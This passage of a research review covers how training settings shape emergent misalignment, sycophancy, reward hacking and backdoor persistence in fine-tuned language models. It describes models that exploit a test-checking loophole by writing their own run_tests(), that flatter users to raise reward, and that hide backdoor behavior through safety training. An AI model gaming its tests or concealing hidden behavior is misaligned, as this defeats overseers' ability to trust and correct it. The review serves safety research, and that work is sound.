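How closely misalignment followed the loss depended on the questions. Across the runs with different schedules, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark, but 0.51 on 200 ordinary user questions. Based on the squared correlations, the loss accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in scores on the benchmark questions and 26 percent on the ordinary ones. The ordinary questions are closer to what emergent misalignment means, and the loss leaves most of the variation on them unexplained. Some of that variation is surely noise, since scores on ordinary questions differed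 less between runs, but the data cannot rule out a modest effect of the path training took to reach a given loss.

The search was also fairly narrow. Training losses for schedules with the same peak rate ended close together, so the runs may have stayed similar throughout. The experiment had no matched version trained on good financial advice, so part of the misalignment that Zhang and colleagues measured could be damage from fine-tuning in general. In the same study, even highly rated chemistry answers from a public forum caused some broad misalignment.

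### Amount of learning and path

One of the two studies found that a lower learning rate avoids most misalignment, and the other found that changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't help. They seem to disagree because they held different things equal. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models that had learned about the same amount of skill, while Zhang and colleagues compared models with similar training loss. Loss can keep falling long after a model has fully learned a skill, as the model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right.

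Suppose the training loss falls from 1.0 to 0.5 over a full run. The model has nearly all of the skill by 0.6, and misalignment becomes measurable only below 0.55. Stopping at 0.57 gives a skilled and aligned model, and so does a full-length run at a lower learning rate that ends at 0.57. Every schedule that continues to 0.5 ends in misalignment. In this example, the amount of learning explains both findings. With medical advice, misalignment would become measurable at a loss of about 0.8, long before the model had the skill.

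This is the simplest reading, and the evidence for it is decent, but it is not proven for very low learning rates. The schedules' peak rates differed only threefold (0.00001 and 0.00003), whereas GPT-4o's rate fell 33-fold. Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability at the same training loss, so a large enough reduction might also preserve alignment better than less training would. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 at the usual rate and at 3 percent of it, then comparing saved versions at the same loss, would settle the question for at least one model.

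### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

Both studies used LoRA, and Schreiber and Goldstein kept the rank at 32 throughout. Changing the rank changes which weight updates are possible, so there is less reason to expect the amount of learning to fully explain results across different ranks. One popular guess is that a very small adapter lacks the capacity to represent a narrow rule about code, so it learns a broad one instead.

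Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested this on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained adapters of four ranks on the insecure-code data, each for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001. They then sampled 800 answers from each model to the original eight questions and counted those that were coherent and misaligned.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only |
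|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The second column matters because models trained on code often answer in code, which gives misalignment less chance to show.

Rank 64 also reached a lower training loss than rank 1, so the model that fitted the data better was less misaligned. If misalignment depended only on how much the model learned, rank 64 would have been more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt repeated ranks 1 and 64 at about a third and about three times the original learning rate, and rank 1 was still more misaligned wherever both adapters had learned the task. At the lowest rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and showed no extra misalignment.

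The comparison across ranks used one seed per rank. Across five seeds at rank 32, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 0.12 to 4.75 percent, so the differences between neighboring ranks could easily be chance. The 9-point difference between ranks 1 and 64 is about twice that range and harder to attribute to chance. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank.

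The comparison with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, is based on more runs. Pooled over four seeds, 3.4 percent of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning on the same data. Full fine-tuning ended at a higher training loss with its standard settings, which might have explained the gap. But when its loss matched LoRA's, at a learning rate of 0.000003, still only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned, compared with 2 of 800 for the secure-code version. Most answers in that run were code, so the test was not very sensitive, but other full fine-tuning recipes gave similarly low rates.

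Drake and Eberstadt propose that the model has a general tendency toward villainous behavior before this fine-tuning. A small LoRA adapter can easily lower its loss by amplifying that tendency, while full fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn insecure coding separately. To test this, they found a direction in the model's activations that separates misaligned from aligned answers. LoRA's weight changes pointed along this direction 3.7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. The concentration disappeared when they used a second direction, built without any misaligned fine-tuning data, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the behavioral result.

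The method made little difference for medical advice, where 25 percent of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 22 percent after full fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't rely on a higher rank or full fine-tuning to prevent misalignment when the data is openly harmful. Raising the rank to limit misalignment also conflicts with protecting privacy. In the TRAP experiments on private records, reducing the LoRA rank from 64 to 1 cut memorization sharply, but in the misalignment experiments the same change went with eight times as much misalignment.

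### Batch size and weight decay

There is little evidence on how training length and learning rate affect emergent misalignment. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, ran a large set of emergent misalignment experiments on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but kept the batch size at 16 and the weight decay at 0.01 while they varied the data. Comparing studies doesn't help much. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models of around 30 billion weights on insecure code for 43 steps with a batch size of 128 and found no consistent effect. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-weight model for 750 steps with a batch size of 8 and found one. The number of steps could explain the difference, but so could the model family or the questions.

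In LoRA, weight decay shrinks the trained correction, which pulls the model back toward the original. This is a helpful direction, but as with memorization, fine-tuning runs are too short for weight decay to have much effect. Over 750 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.1 removes less than 0.1 percent of the correction.

### More epochs under a constraint

Changing what the model is trained to do had a much larger effect than any schedule. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misaligned answers and repair them when the researchers adjusted the features by hand. During fine-tuning they then penalized the model for pushing these features in the harmful direction. For features that rise with misalignment, the training loss becomes

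$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{k}\max\!\left(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{original}}\right)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero unless a feature grows beyond its strength in the original model.

After one epoch of ordinary training on incorrect financial advice, 40 percent of responses to unrelated prompts were misaligned. With the penalty, and with the later layers of the model frozen, the rate fell from a similar level to 3 percent. The model still gave bad financial advice about as often, and its task loss was barely higher. A model can therefore fit the narrow data almost equally well without the broad harm. The schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried did not produce such a model on their own, perhaps because the task loss does not reward a model for confining the harm to finance.

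When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned even with strong penalties on the original features. It also returned when they froze the later layers, so changes to those layers were not necessary for its return. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could also cause misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. Continued training had apparently produced misalignment through these other features. The longer runs also used a constant learning rate, so they differed from the shorter runs in more than the number of epochs.

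This fits the view that longer training makes misalignment worse, and it weakens the case for relying on a constraint instead of choosing when to stop training. If a developer tests the constrained model after one epoch but trains the released model for five, the test may miss misalignment that develops later.

### Choosing when to stop

Earlier work reported that a rank-1 adapter's weights rotated suddenly as misalignment emerged, a signal that could help developers decide when to stop training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this rotation while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. A rotation appeared around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later ones, and such signals did not consistently match the misalignment in the model's answers. They tested both a rank-1 and a rank-32 adapter, but with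 different learning rates and scaling, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rank. Developers therefore have to test saved versions of the model on actual questions to decide when to stop.

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that ask for the same kind of work as the training data than to prompts on the same topic. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for example, is more likely to go wrong when tutoring about sports than when summarizing a medical text. A version of a model could therefore pass a test that covers the right topics but only one kind of request, even though it is already misaligned on other kinds.

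Repairing a model afterward may be an alternative to stopping training in time. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on good answers from almost any topic and kind of request brought misalignment close to zero. Rao and colleagues saw a similar recovery after only 40 examples, and the repaired model seemed to resist further bad advice. But their good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, bad advice misaligned the model again.

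An early-stopped model that passes ordinary tests may still be partly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein instructed two of their early-stopped models to be evil or malicious. Under the "evil" instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, fairly close to the 36 percent of its secure-code version and well below the 74 percent of the fully trained one. Qwen3-235B gave them 43 to 48 percent of the time under hostile instructions, much nearer to its fully trained version (52 to 53 percent) than to its secure-code version (21 to 27 percent). Stopping early seems to have prevented most of the misalignment from forming in DeepSeek-V3.1, but in Qwen3-235B much of it was probably already present, and a hostile prompt was enough to reveal it.

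## Sycophancy and reward hacking in preference and reward training

In preference and reward training, an answer can score well by flattering the person who rates it or exploiting flaws in the program that tests it. The KL penalty, a setting that most supervised fine-tuning doesn't use, partly determines how far a model moves toward such answers.

### The KL penalty

For a given prompt, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives the answer $y$, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the trained model gives it. Reward training tries to maximize

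$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward. The KL term is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the trained model's answers, which is zero if the two models behave identically. The setting $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

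In words, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer with 80 percent probability and a flattering one with 20 percent. The table shows the flattering answer's probability after training if it earns one more unit of reward than the correct answer, and if it earns one unit less.

| β | Flattery earns 1 more | Flattery earns 1 less |
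|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.001% |

In this example, β controls only how far the model moves, and the reward determines the direction.

Some papers define β the other way round. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences.) DPO also has a β that works like a KL penalty, but its scale varies. OLMo 3 uses a β of 5 with log-probabilities averaged over the length of each answer, so this value is not comparable with the 0.1 common elsewhere.

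According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a KL penalty can curb reward hacking but also keeps the model from finding better answers. That gives developers a reason to set the penalty's coefficient, β, low. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of reward hacking, mostly used 0.001. At that value, the formula multiplies the odds of an answer that earns one extra unit of reward by $e^{1000}$. The penalty then hardly limits where the model would end up if training continued. Training ends before the model gets there, so the learning rate and the number of steps matter more than β.

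### When reward training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user's message reveals. A real model can word its agreement or disagreement in many ways, each with its own reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement on a prompt exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher over the agreeing answers than over the correcting ones.

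This reduces to comparing average rewards when the penalty is strong, but a few answers with unusually high rewards can decide the outcome when it is weak. Suppose every answer that corrects the user gets a reward of 1, while one in a hundred answers that agree gets 3 and the rest get 0. Correcting the user then has a much higher average reward. A model that initially agrees 20 percent of the time ends up agreeing 10 percent of the time with β = 1, 15 percent with β = 0.5 and 88 percent with β = 0.25. A developer who tested only β = 1 would conclude that this reward reduces sycophancy.

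The paper also argues that a model already confident in the right answer is practically immune, but this too depends on the penalty. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, a flattering answer still rises from 0.1 percent probability to 96 percent. A real run might never get there, since the model would first have to produce such an answer during training.

The reward favors agreement because the people who compare answers tend to favor it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this preference in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59 percent of the time. In the usual statistical model, the difference in reward between two answers is the log-odds that people prefer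 one to the other. If two answers differed only in agreeableness, the reward gap would therefore be 0.35 units, and the probability of the flattering answer would rise from 20 percent to 26 percent with β = 1, or to 90 percent with β = 0.1.

This calculation overstates the danger, because people often preferred agreement where the user was right. For false claims about moral or personal matters, people favored the more agreeable response by only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, but by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of chatbot answers. In a third dataset, they slightly favored the less agreeable response. The calculation still shows how a mild preference can become a strong tendency.

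Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with the models. The agreeing responses received a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

They then tested whether this tilt predicts behavior, using best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement earned a higher reward and decreased on the others. This supports the theory's central prediction, but N is not a training setting, and they did not vary β. A separate reward-trained model was more sycophantic than its supervised version.

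### Which stage makes a model sycophantic

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models after each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
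| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Takes the user's side on matters of opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates or protects the user in personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning could raise it much more, taking SmolLM3 from 24.5 to 53.4 percent on the first test, although the base model had scored 65.9 percent before an intermediate stage of training lowered the figure. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in its final reward training, which used tasks with checkable answers, so a human preference for flattery does not easily explain it.

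Preference training may still have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the supervised data came from other language models that had gone through preference training.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in OLMo 3 7B. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12.5 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6 percent after DPO. In Tülu 3, the rate instead fell from 11.4 to 7.0 percent, in line with Yang and colleagues' result.

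The form of the objection probably explains much of the disagreement about OLMo 3. When the user named a specific wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5 percent of the time before DPO, which left little room for an increase, and 96.7 percent after it. Yang and colleagues used objections that escalated to include arguments and citations, and the starting rate was already 60.5 percent. A developer who tested only strong objections could miss a large change in how the model reacts to mild ones.

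Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the preference data. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections about 22 times as often as the smaller one. Training on only these pairs raised the rate of giving in to above a third. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6 percent, but the resulting model was much worse at answering the questions.

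The pairs look harmless. Only 4 percent contain more than one exchange, and the researchers found no clear example of a model giving in to the user. Removing 60,000 suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy, though *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a slight reduction after removing 30,000 with a different filter. A developer who searches the data for sycophantic answers would probably find nothing to remove.

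### The missing sweeps

Blank and colleagues did vary the amount of preference training. They trained OLMo 3 for one epoch on random subsets of the Qwen pairs.

| Preference pairs | Steps (128 pairs each) | Gives in to objections |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 156 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 391 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 586 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 781 | 33.0% |

The steady rise in sycophancy is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's ability to tell preferred from rejected answers improved along a similar curve, so the rise looks like an ordinary effect of more training. Stopping early would reduce sycophancy, but the model would also learn less of what the developer wanted it to learn from the data.

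In another experiment, they trained 24 models at three learning rates and four values of β to test a way of selecting data, but did not analyze the settings separately. All 24 were less sycophantic than two models trained on the same number of pairs with OLMo 3's own settings, even though the 24 had learning rates at least 60 times as high and trained for eight epochs instead of one. This doesn't show that higher learning rates and more epochs reduce sycophancy, because the 24 models also used LoRA and were trained on only the first 20 tokens of each answer.

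No study seems to have measured how sycophancy changes when only the learning rate, weight decay, dropout or number of epochs is varied. The results on refusals and emergent misalignment are a poor substitute, because training can reward flattery, whereas the loss of refusals is usually a side effect.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran repeated rounds of DPO in which each new model learned to prefer the previous model's answers, and varied β and the amount of data. In these runs they measured traits such as superstitious optimism and misanthropy, rather than sycophancy or reward hacking. Traits often grew until they reached an extreme when each round continued from the last model, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. The only exception among the restarted runs combined a constant learning rate with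 a large dataset, and its growth stopped after the second round.

The KL formula suggests why restarting matters. If the reward stays the same but each round uses the latest model as its reference, $k$ rounds multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{kr/\beta}$, so ten rounds with β = 1 have the same effect as one round with β = 0.1. In the two-answer example, those ten rounds would raise flattery from 20 percent to over 99.9 percent, even though each round had a strong penalty. A developer who updates a model every month and reports only β would leave out the number of rounds, which matters most.

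### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering. In an account published in May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues likewise cite the episode as a case of giving too much weight to short-term preferences.

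This was a change in what the training rewarded, and OpenAI did not attribute the problem to the learning rate, the batch size or the KL penalty. The case is therefore weak evidence that optimizer settings cause sycophancy.

The line between hyperparameters and the reward is not perfectly sharp, since the weight of a reward signal is also a number chosen before training. Suppose the main signal favors the correct answer by 1 unit and user ratings favor the flattering one by 2. If the ratings have a weight of 0.25, the correct answer leads by 0.5. If they have a weight of 0.75, the flattering answer leads by 0.5. With β = 0.1, the probability of the flattering answer falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent in the first case and rises to 97 percent in the second. Changing the weight can reverse which answer has the higher total reward, while changing β cannot.

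OpenAI also said that its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and that its other evaluations and user trials had looked good.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the training method fixed. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with another language model as the judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one judge's instructions emphasized the value and another's emphasized its opposite. Models trained with the first kind of judge agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of responses, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained with the second. The rate was higher with the first kind of judge for all 20 values.

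A gap of 3 points is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap had no consistent direction. But the 3-point gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. The judge's instructions determined which way the models' behavior shifted, and longer training increased the shift.

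### When reward hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues studied when reward hacking begins in 325 runs that trained Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. In most runs, the researchers told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but did not show it the function. The model could therefore earn the full reward for a wrong program by writing its own run_tests() that accepted it. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploited this loophole.

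A working program and a successful exploit earn the same reward here, so the KL formula predicts that the ratio between them on each problem should stay constant during training. If the model starts with 20 percent correct programs and 1 percent exploits on a problem, it would end with about 5 percent exploits. On a harder problem where it starts with 0.1 percent correct programs and 1 percent exploits, it would end with 91 percent exploits. In real training, the model uses the same weights for all problems, so an exploit learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones.

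Sampling more responses per prompt made reward hacking start earlier in training. If the model hacks 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one response to a prompt contains an exploit is 15 percent with 16 responses and 47 percent with 64. Once an exploit appears and earns a high reward, training makes it more likely. However, the study measures onset in steps, and a step with 64 responses per prompt includes four times as many responses as one with 16, so hacking could start at an earlier step and still take more responses overall.

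Prompt order also mattered. When training began with the easy problems, a common practice, hacking took over earlier than under many other orders. This may be because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct programs compete with exploits.

The learning rate also shifted the onset of hacking, and a lower rate seems to delay it. Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times at a rate of 0.00003 and repeatedly split these runs into two random halves. The halves always had the same typical onset, whereas onset varied a lot between repeated runs at the default rate of 0.00007. The most likely explanation is that hacking hardly ever took over at the lower rate, because the researchers record the last step of a run as its onset when hacking never takes over. But a lower learning rate also slows down learning in general, and the study does not compare runs at the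 point where they solve equally many problems honestly. The researchers varied the KL penalty between 0.001 and 0.01 too, but do not report its effect.

Some evidence suggests that changing the order of prompts can delay reward hacking without reducing ability. Researchers built a simulator of the training process, used it to choose four promising orders, and tested them in real runs. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later than with four standard orders. Just before that point, the models also wrote 4.7 percent more programs that were correct without hacking.

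Single runs are an unreliable guide to the onset of hacking. Across eight combinations of settings, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five other runs with the same settings by 24 percent on average and by 45 percent at most. The model's initial hacking rate did not reliably predict onset either, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

### Six training objectives at small and large budgets

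A KL penalty can also limit changes during fine-tuning on harmless data, where the concern is the loss of refusals. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. The learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank were the same throughout. Besides supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they tested four alternatives:

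- supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty
- ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference for safe answers over unsafe ones
- inoculation prompting, in which half of the training prompts explicitly ask for bad behavior, so that the model does not learn to show it unasked
- conditional fine-tuning, in which a tag marks each example as safe or unsafe

The objectives hardly differed in how often jailbreaks succeeded after training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but they diverged at 200,000 or more. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful-response rate of 8.7 percent with ORPO and 9.3 percent with inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0 percent of the problems, compared with 73.5 percent for the inoculation-prompting model, so some of the ORPO model's safety may have come from learning less.

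In the paper's results for mathematics, the harmful-response rate across all budgets averaged 11.5 percent with the KL penalty and 8.5 percent with plain supervised fine-tuning, a difference of about three standard errors. This suggests that the penalty did not slow the growth of this vulnerability on mathematics, contrary to the paper's conclusion. On the other three datasets, the two rates were within a percentage point of each other.

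At large budgets, supervised fine-tuning made Llama more likely to choose answers typical of a manipulative, narcissistic or psychopathic person, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found no significant change with the KL penalty or ORPO. The KL result is surprising because the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001. Even a KL divergence of 10, which would be a drastic change in behavior, adds only 0.01 to the loss. They tested no other coefficient, so we don't know whether a stronger penalty would also protect refusals.

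ORPO's advantage is also hard to attribute to its objective alone. ORPO and DPO both trained on pairs that included unsafe answers as the rejected option, and plain supervised fine-tuning did not use these answers. DPO did little better than supervised fine-tuning, so the extra data was not sufficient to produce ORPO's advantage, though it may have been necessary.

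## Whether backdoors survive later training

A developer who suspects that a model contains a backdoor cannot rely on ordinary later training to remove it while preserving the model's other behavior, because the later training data almost never contains the trigger.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

Suppose a backdoored model switches to French whenever three odd words appear in its input, and a developer fine-tunes it on ordinary English text. The three words never appear together in that text, so training never penalizes the switch to French. The backdoor weakens only if updates made for other reasons disturb the weights it depends on.

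*Fine-Pruning* (2018), an early paper on image classifiers, described an extreme case in which clean images did not activate the units that carried the backdoor, so the gradients for those units were close to zero and fine-tuning hardly changed them. This argument applies only partly to language models trained with AdamW, because AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size. The data does not move a weight whose gradient is exactly zero, but a weight with a tiny, steady gradient can move about as far as any other.

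*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) estimates how far the weights have to move to disable a backdoor. Its backdoor loss measures the error on triggered inputs, counting the attacker's chosen answer as correct, so a high loss means the backdoor has stopped working. If the backdoored model is at a minimum of this loss, the approximation used earlier for forgetting pretraining text also applies. Under that approximation, moving the weights twice as far in one direction raises the loss four times as much, though even a long move in a direction of low sharpness barely raises it.

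The approximation also suggests that the learning rate matters more than the number of steps. If $T$ steps of size $\gamma$ all point the same way, they cover a distance of $\gamma T$. If their directions are unrelated, they cover about $\gamma\sqrt{T}$. Raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies the effect on the backdoor by 100 in both cases, as long as the approximation holds. Taking ten times as many steps multiplies it by 100 if the steps all point the same way, but only by 10 if their directions are unrelated. Once the model fits the clean data, further steps mostly cancel out and add even less.

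Wei and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers containing four kinds of backdoor, using all the clean training images. Most of the backdoors still worked afterward. The researchers then moved the weights further in the direction fine-tuning had taken them, without any more training. The backdoors began to fail while the loss on clean images hardly changed, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

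Weight decay shrinks weights even when they receive no gradient. Training on clean data restores the weights that wanted behavior depends on, so over a long enough run decay should weaken a backdoor more than it weakens wanted behavior, though this is slow, as it is with memorized text. At a learning rate of 0.00003 and a weight decay of 0.1, a weight with no gradient shrinks by 0.3 percent in 1,000 steps and takes about 231,000 steps to halve.

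### The sleeper agents study

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then put them through standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which targets the unsafe behavior directly. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they hid the behavior instead of losing it.

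The study compared kinds of safety training, and the survey's account of it mentions no comparison of learning rates or weight decays. The study is good evidence that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that the same training would have failed at every learning rate.

Backdoors can also fade without any attempt to remove them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining three backdoored versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoors, which had worked almost every time, weakened slowly and unevenly. One that faded faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about the cause. Weight decay can't have had much direct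 effect, because even at a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, it would remove less than 2 percent of an earlier update in 1,700 steps.

### Higher learning rates

Experiments on older models mostly found that a higher learning rate removes backdoors better but reduces accuracy more. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) found this pattern in BERT, an early language model. In image classifiers, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) removed a backdoor within one epoch at a learning rate of 0.1, but smaller rates kept accuracy higher. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tested four rates in the fine-tuning step of its own removal method. A rate of 0.001 gave the best accuracy but failed to remove some strong backdoors, 0.1 badly damaged accuracy, and 0.01 was the best compromise.

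A learning-rate schedule can reduce this trade-off. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) updated small image classifiers 15 times on gradually changing images. At a constant learning rate of 0.5, every backdoor worked less than half the time after one update, but final accuracy on photographs was 60 percent instead of 92. When the rate rose from zero to 0.5 and fell back to zero within each update, one update still usually removed the backdoor, and final accuracy was 91 percent. Training for more epochs was a less efficient and less stable way to remove backdoors.

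Li and colleagues also proved that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor, but only for a loss with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can settle at one where the backdoor still works.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) tested a grid of learning rates and weight decays in language models and found that a backdoor survived 25 epochs of clean fine-tuning at standard learning rates.

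### Weight decay and the number of steps in long runs

Weight decay has more time to act in long training runs. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) is the most systematic test of it. In each round of federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. In these experiments, a tenth of the participants were malicious for 200 rounds and then left, and the honest ones trained a small image classifier for another 4,000 rounds. A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack that it keeps working on more than half of triggered images.

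The table shows what happened when the honest participants changed one setting. The ranges cover four attacks, and the lifespan is the longest each attack achieved.

| Change by honest participants | Fall in lifespan | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.05 → 0.5 | 87–100% | little up to a rate of 0.2 |
| Weight decay 0.0001 → 0.001 | 62–100% | up to 2.4 points (6.2 in one attack) |
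| Batch size 128 → 32 | over 70% | under 1 point in three attacks |
| Epochs per round 2 → 20 | over 91% | under 3 points (6.3 in one attack) |
| Momentum 0.8 → 0.99 | 47–85% | up to 24.8 points |

Smaller batches and more epochs both mean more steps, so the number of steps clearly mattered here. Weight decay also mattered much more than it could in a short fine-tuning run. By the end of the attack, the standard learning rate had fallen to about 0.03. With a weight decay of 0.001, each weight shrank by 0.003 percent per step, before counting momentum. That is ten times as much as in the language-model example above, and training continued for thousands of rounds.

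These settings also applied during the attack, when honest and malicious updates were competing. Some backdoors may have disappeared sooner because they were weaker to begin with, so the percentages may overstate the effect of later training alone. In a regression, the five settings together explained only 17 percent of the variation in how long backdoors lasted.

Lachnit and Karame also found that a test's settings can make a backdoor look more persistent than it is. In one published test, the honest participants' learning rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began. A constant rate of 0.02 shortened the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79 percent, but also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7 percent.

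### Removing one backdoor weakens others

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model against it directly. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether this also removes backdoors the developer doesn't know about. They used six models, two each from the Qwen3 (1.7 and 8 billion weights), Llama 3 and Gaperon (both 1 and 8 billion) families. Most of the models contained eight harmless backdoors, which made the model switch to French or German, write positively or negatively, use only capitals or only lowercase, or produce one of two fixed sentences.

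To remove one backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text at a learning rate of 0.00003. About 1 percent of the passages (some 200) contained the known trigger followed by the passage's normal continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other kinds.

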